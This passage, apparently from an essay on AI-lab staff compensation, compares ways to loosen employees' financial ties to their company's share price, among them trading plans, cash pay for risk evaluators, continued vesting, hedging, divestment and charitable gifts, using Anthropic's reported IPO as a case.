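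When staff know the sale dates in advance, they have a reason to protect the share price on those dates. More frequent sales weaken that reason. If a safety delay lowers the price by 10% for three months, someone who sells $4 million of shares once a year loses $400,000 if her sale falls in that period. If she sold $1 million every quarter instead, she would lose $100,000. But quarterly tender offers would be a heavy burden for a private company, because each one requires legal work and must stay open for weeks.

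### Preset trading plans

Staff at a listed company can spread their sales more easily with a preset trading plan (a Rule 10b5-1 plan in US law), under which they instruct a broker in advance to sell shares on fixed terms. An employee sets up the plan when she has no inside information, and the sales then go ahead whatever she learns later. Ordinary staff must wait at least 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale, and directors and senior officers at least 90.

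These plans could especially help risk evaluators. An evaluator who has just seen alarming test results may be unable to sell legally until the company discloses them, which can leave her less able than other staff to reduce her stake. If a plan is already running, her stake shrinks on schedule, and nobody can reasonably accuse her of selling before she raised the alarm. She still has a stake through her unsold shares, and the plan does not loosen the other three ties.

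In July 2026, Anthropic was discussing whether to make every employee sell shares through a fixed trading plan after its IPO, according to Reuters' *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. A fuller account by 董, *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, gives the company's three reasons: to avoid insider-trading accusations, to spread out sales that might depress the price, and to keep information flowing freely among staff after the listing.

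The last reason matters for safety culture, because a listed company can reduce the risk of insider trading by telling its employees less, which leaves fewer of them able to spot a problem. Dario Amodei is known for speaking openly to staff, with long talks twice a month. If compulsory plans let that continue, they might do more for safety by keeping employees informed than by changing what they own.

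The drawback is that staff lose the freedom to choose when to sell. Such a rule would also have been very unusual. 董 cites a law firm's finding that only 13% of the companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade solely through these plans. Liz Walsh, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, said more companies were considering using them more widely, especially start-ups with a lot of confidential technology.

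It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic adopted the rule. The company had made no final decision in July, and Reuters' later *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* still described the rule only as something the company had considered. Fore's account of what staff could sell on the first day mentions no such requirement. Anyone selling under a new plan that day would have had to adopt it by about 20 October, before the company published its prospectus. The rule is therefore less likely to have applied from the start, although Anthropic could have introduced it for later sales.

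Even a compulsory plan would control only how people sell, so an employee could still keep all her shares. To reduce employees' exposure, a lab would have to sell a set fraction of their shares automatically as they vest, unless the employee objected.

### Cash pay and continued vesting

Paying risk evaluators in cash instead of shares stops their exposure from growing. If they resigned, they would lose future pay rather than unvested shares, but the amount could be the same. If the engineer with the $4 million grant leaves after two years, she gives up $2 million in unvested shares. If the company had promised her $1 million a year in cash instead, she would also give up $2 million, though another employer might well offer her as much.

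The difference comes from growth. If the share price quadruples in those two years, the evaluator's unvested shares are worth $8 million, far more than a rival would pay for two years of her work. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $965 billion in three years, as 董 notes, so some of its staff must have had unvested shares worth many times what anyone else would have paid them. Cash pay doesn't tie her to the lab in this way, but she keeps any shares she already owns, and her managers still set her next salary.

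No leading lab is known to pay its evaluators entirely in cash. A large lab could afford to do this for a small team, but colleagues might take the team's warnings less seriously.

Continued vesting would let someone who resigns over safety keep earning her unvested shares on the original schedule. For the researcher with $10 million in unvested shares, this would remove the largest known cost of resigning. But she would still lose money if her criticism or a new law hurt the company. Paying her in cash instead, at the share price on the day she left, would solve that problem.

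The hard part is deciding who qualifies. If the company decides, it gains a new way to reward people who leave quietly. If anyone can qualify by citing safety, many people leaving for other reasons will do so. If 400 people left a lab in a year, each with $3 million of unvested shares, and all cited safety, the lab would have to honour $1.2 billion in shares that it would otherwise have cancelled. An independent panel could judge the claims, but it would need access to confidential test results, and an employee could not be sure of its decision before she resigned.

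No AI lab is known to offer continued vesting to staff who resign over safety. Some Wall Street banks have let staff who leave for government jobs keep deferred shares that they would otherwise forfeit, and some companies let long-serving staff continue vesting after they retire. Those rules are easier to apply because a government job or a retirement age is easier to verify than a motive. A lab could avoid judging motives by offering everyone who leaves a few months of continued vesting, whatever their reason. This would cost more per safety resignation because the lab would also be paying people who left for other reasons.

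### Hedging

An employee who can't sell shares might instead buy protection against a fall in the share price, such as a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. In principle, this could also reduce the price risk on unvested shares, which selling cannot do.

Suppose the researcher buys one-year put options that let her sell $10 million of shares at today's price, matching the value of her unvested stock. If the price halves, the options pay her $5 million, which offsets the loss on her unvested shares. For a stock as volatile as a newly listed AI lab's, this protection might cost around $2.5 million a year. She could pay for it by giving up some of the gain if the price rises, which would loosen her tie to growth further.

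But if she resigns, she loses her unvested shares and keeps the options that hedged them, so she now profits if the price falls. A public warning from her would then have little credibility, and she might face an insider-trading investigation.

Company rules often forbid staff from hedging their shares. US law bars directors and senior officers of listed companies from selling their company's shares short, a way of profiting from a fall in the price. It doesn't ban hedging by ordinary staff, but listed companies must tell shareholders what their hedging policy is, and many prohibit the practice. Lock-up agreements usually forbid hedging as well, and private companies' share agreements commonly prevent staff from passing the risk to someone else. Anthropic's staff probably can't hedge shares still under lock-up, and whether they can afterwards will depend on the company's trading policy.

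Staff could still bet against a broad group of AI companies. That would protect them if the whole industry slumped, but not if their own lab lost value because it had delayed a model.

### Divestment and recusal

The US government takes a stricter approach with its officials. A federal employee generally commits a crime if she takes part in a government matter that would affect her financial interests, or those of her spouse or minor children. To avoid this, she can sell the asset, stay out of the decision (recusal) or, in some cases, get a waiver. The rules exempt small holdings, such as up to $15,000 of listed shares in the companies involved in a particular case. An official who has to sell can often postpone the tax on her gains by putting the money into government bonds or diversified funds.

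Under a simpler rule for auditors, people who work on a company's audit, and their immediate families, may not own any of its shares. Neither system lets someone with $26 million in a company's shares judge that company on the grounds that she has reduced her stake from $30 million.

Recusal would be difficult at an AI lab because nearly everyone who understands the models owns shares and would have to step aside. Divestment is more practical for a small group. A lab could require its evaluators to sell all their vested shares and exchange their unvested ones for cash awards of the same value. If 50 evaluators each had $10 million in unvested shares, the exchange would cost $500 million. Anthropic could afford this, since its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, but the evaluators might resent missing later gains and ask to move to other teams.

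Cash awards that vest over time still give people a reason to stay. If an evaluator exchanged $10 million in unvested shares for cash on the same vesting schedule, the award would no longer depend on the share price, but she would still lose $10 million by resigning. To prevent that loss, the lab would also have to let the cash keep vesting after she left.

Anthropic already applies part of this idea to its governance. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees can elect a majority of the board. But the trustees do not approve each model. Some directors also evidently own shares, since non-founder directors were among those who could sell on the first day.

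The filing also describes two kinds of shares that carry votes but no claim on the company's profits. The co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. On paper, they can therefore sell or give away much of their stock without losing control, which weakens the argument that safety-minded founders must keep it. Other employees were to receive a second class of shares, with a vote on certain limited matters. These shares would give staff some influence without tying more of their wealth to the company, though how much influence depends on what they can vote on.

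### Gifts to charity

An employee who gives shares to a donor-advised fund no longer owns them, but she may still have a reason to want their price to rise. While the fund holds the shares, a higher price means more money for the causes she cares about. These funds usually sell donated shares as soon as they can, which removes that reason, but they may have to wait if the shares are private or under lock-up.

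A matching scheme can strengthen her interest in the share price. Anthropic reportedly matched early employees' share donations to charity three for one, on up to half of their grant, and later recruits' donations one for one, on up to a quarter. With a one-for-one match, a gift of $4 million sends $8 million of shares to causes she has chosen. If she values a dollar for those causes at more than 50 cents for herself, she gains more from a rise in the price after the gift than before it. With the three-for-one match, the threshold is 25 cents. The effect lasts until the charity sells.

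Anthropic's charitable giving is large enough for shareholders to notice. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company disclosed its cost to prospective investors before the listing. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* that some staff are considering gifts worth millions of dollars, while many put a family home or support for relatives first. The OpenAI staff who gave shares to donor-advised funds in 2025 had already taken cash for themselves, so they could give without becoming less financially secure.

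Pledging to give shares away loosens the tie less than giving them away. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares, which Fore says could together come to more than $100 billion. Until they do, they still own the shares, and a founder who wants to do as much good as possible with the money may want the price to rise as much as one who plans to spend it. Each founder's shares were worth about $19.9 billion at the listing, so even after honouring the pledge, a founder would keep about $4 billion.

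The founders also received nearly $2 billion in cash between them from the offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026). That is about $280 million each, which is more than enough for lifelong security but only about 1.4% of what they owned.

### Comparing the designs

For risk evaluators, the tie would loosen most if the lab let them sell all their vested shares, exchanged their unvested shares for cash awards, and let those awards continue to vest after a resignation over safety. The researcher would have $13.5 million in savings after tax, no direct stake in the share price, and no existing award to lose by resigning over safety. Her managers would still control her future pay, so she would also need protection against retaliation.

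A lab could hardly offer this to thousands of people. For them, the cheapest improvement is to let former staff sell on the same terms as current staff, and a high dollar cap on sales reduces exposure the most while the company remains private.

| Design | Ties it loosens | Ties it leaves | Main cost | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher sale cap | Vested shares | Unvested shares, future grants, access to later sales | Less reason for staff to stay | OpenAI |
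| Fixed calendar, equal for former staff | Access; vested shares up to the cap | Unvested shares, future grants | Finding buyers in bad years | Anthropic's lock-up releases; OpenAI in part |
| Public listing | Access and vested shares, after the lock-up | Unvested shares, future grants | A price that staff see every day | Anthropic |
| Preset trading plan | Vested shares, gradually | Unvested shares, future grants, access | Less freedom over when to sell | Mostly executives; Anthropic considered it for all staff |
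| Cash pay for evaluators | Growth in vested and unvested shares | Shares already granted; managers' control of pay | Cash, and perhaps colleagues' trust | No leading lab known |
| Continued vesting | Unvested shares, for people who resign | Vested shares, future grants, access | Disputes over who qualifies | Some banks, for staff who enter government |
| Hedging | Price risk on vested and unvested shares | Loss of unvested shares on leaving; future grants; access | High price; a reward if the company does badly | Many companies forbid it |
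| Divestment, with cash for unvested shares | Vested shares, access, and the price risk on unvested shares | Loss of unvested cash on leaving; future pay | Missed gains for staff; cash for the company | US officials and auditors, for shares they own |
| Gift to charity | Personal ownership of vested shares | Unvested shares, future grants, access; hopes for the fund until it sells | No cash for the donor | OpenAI and Anthropic staff |
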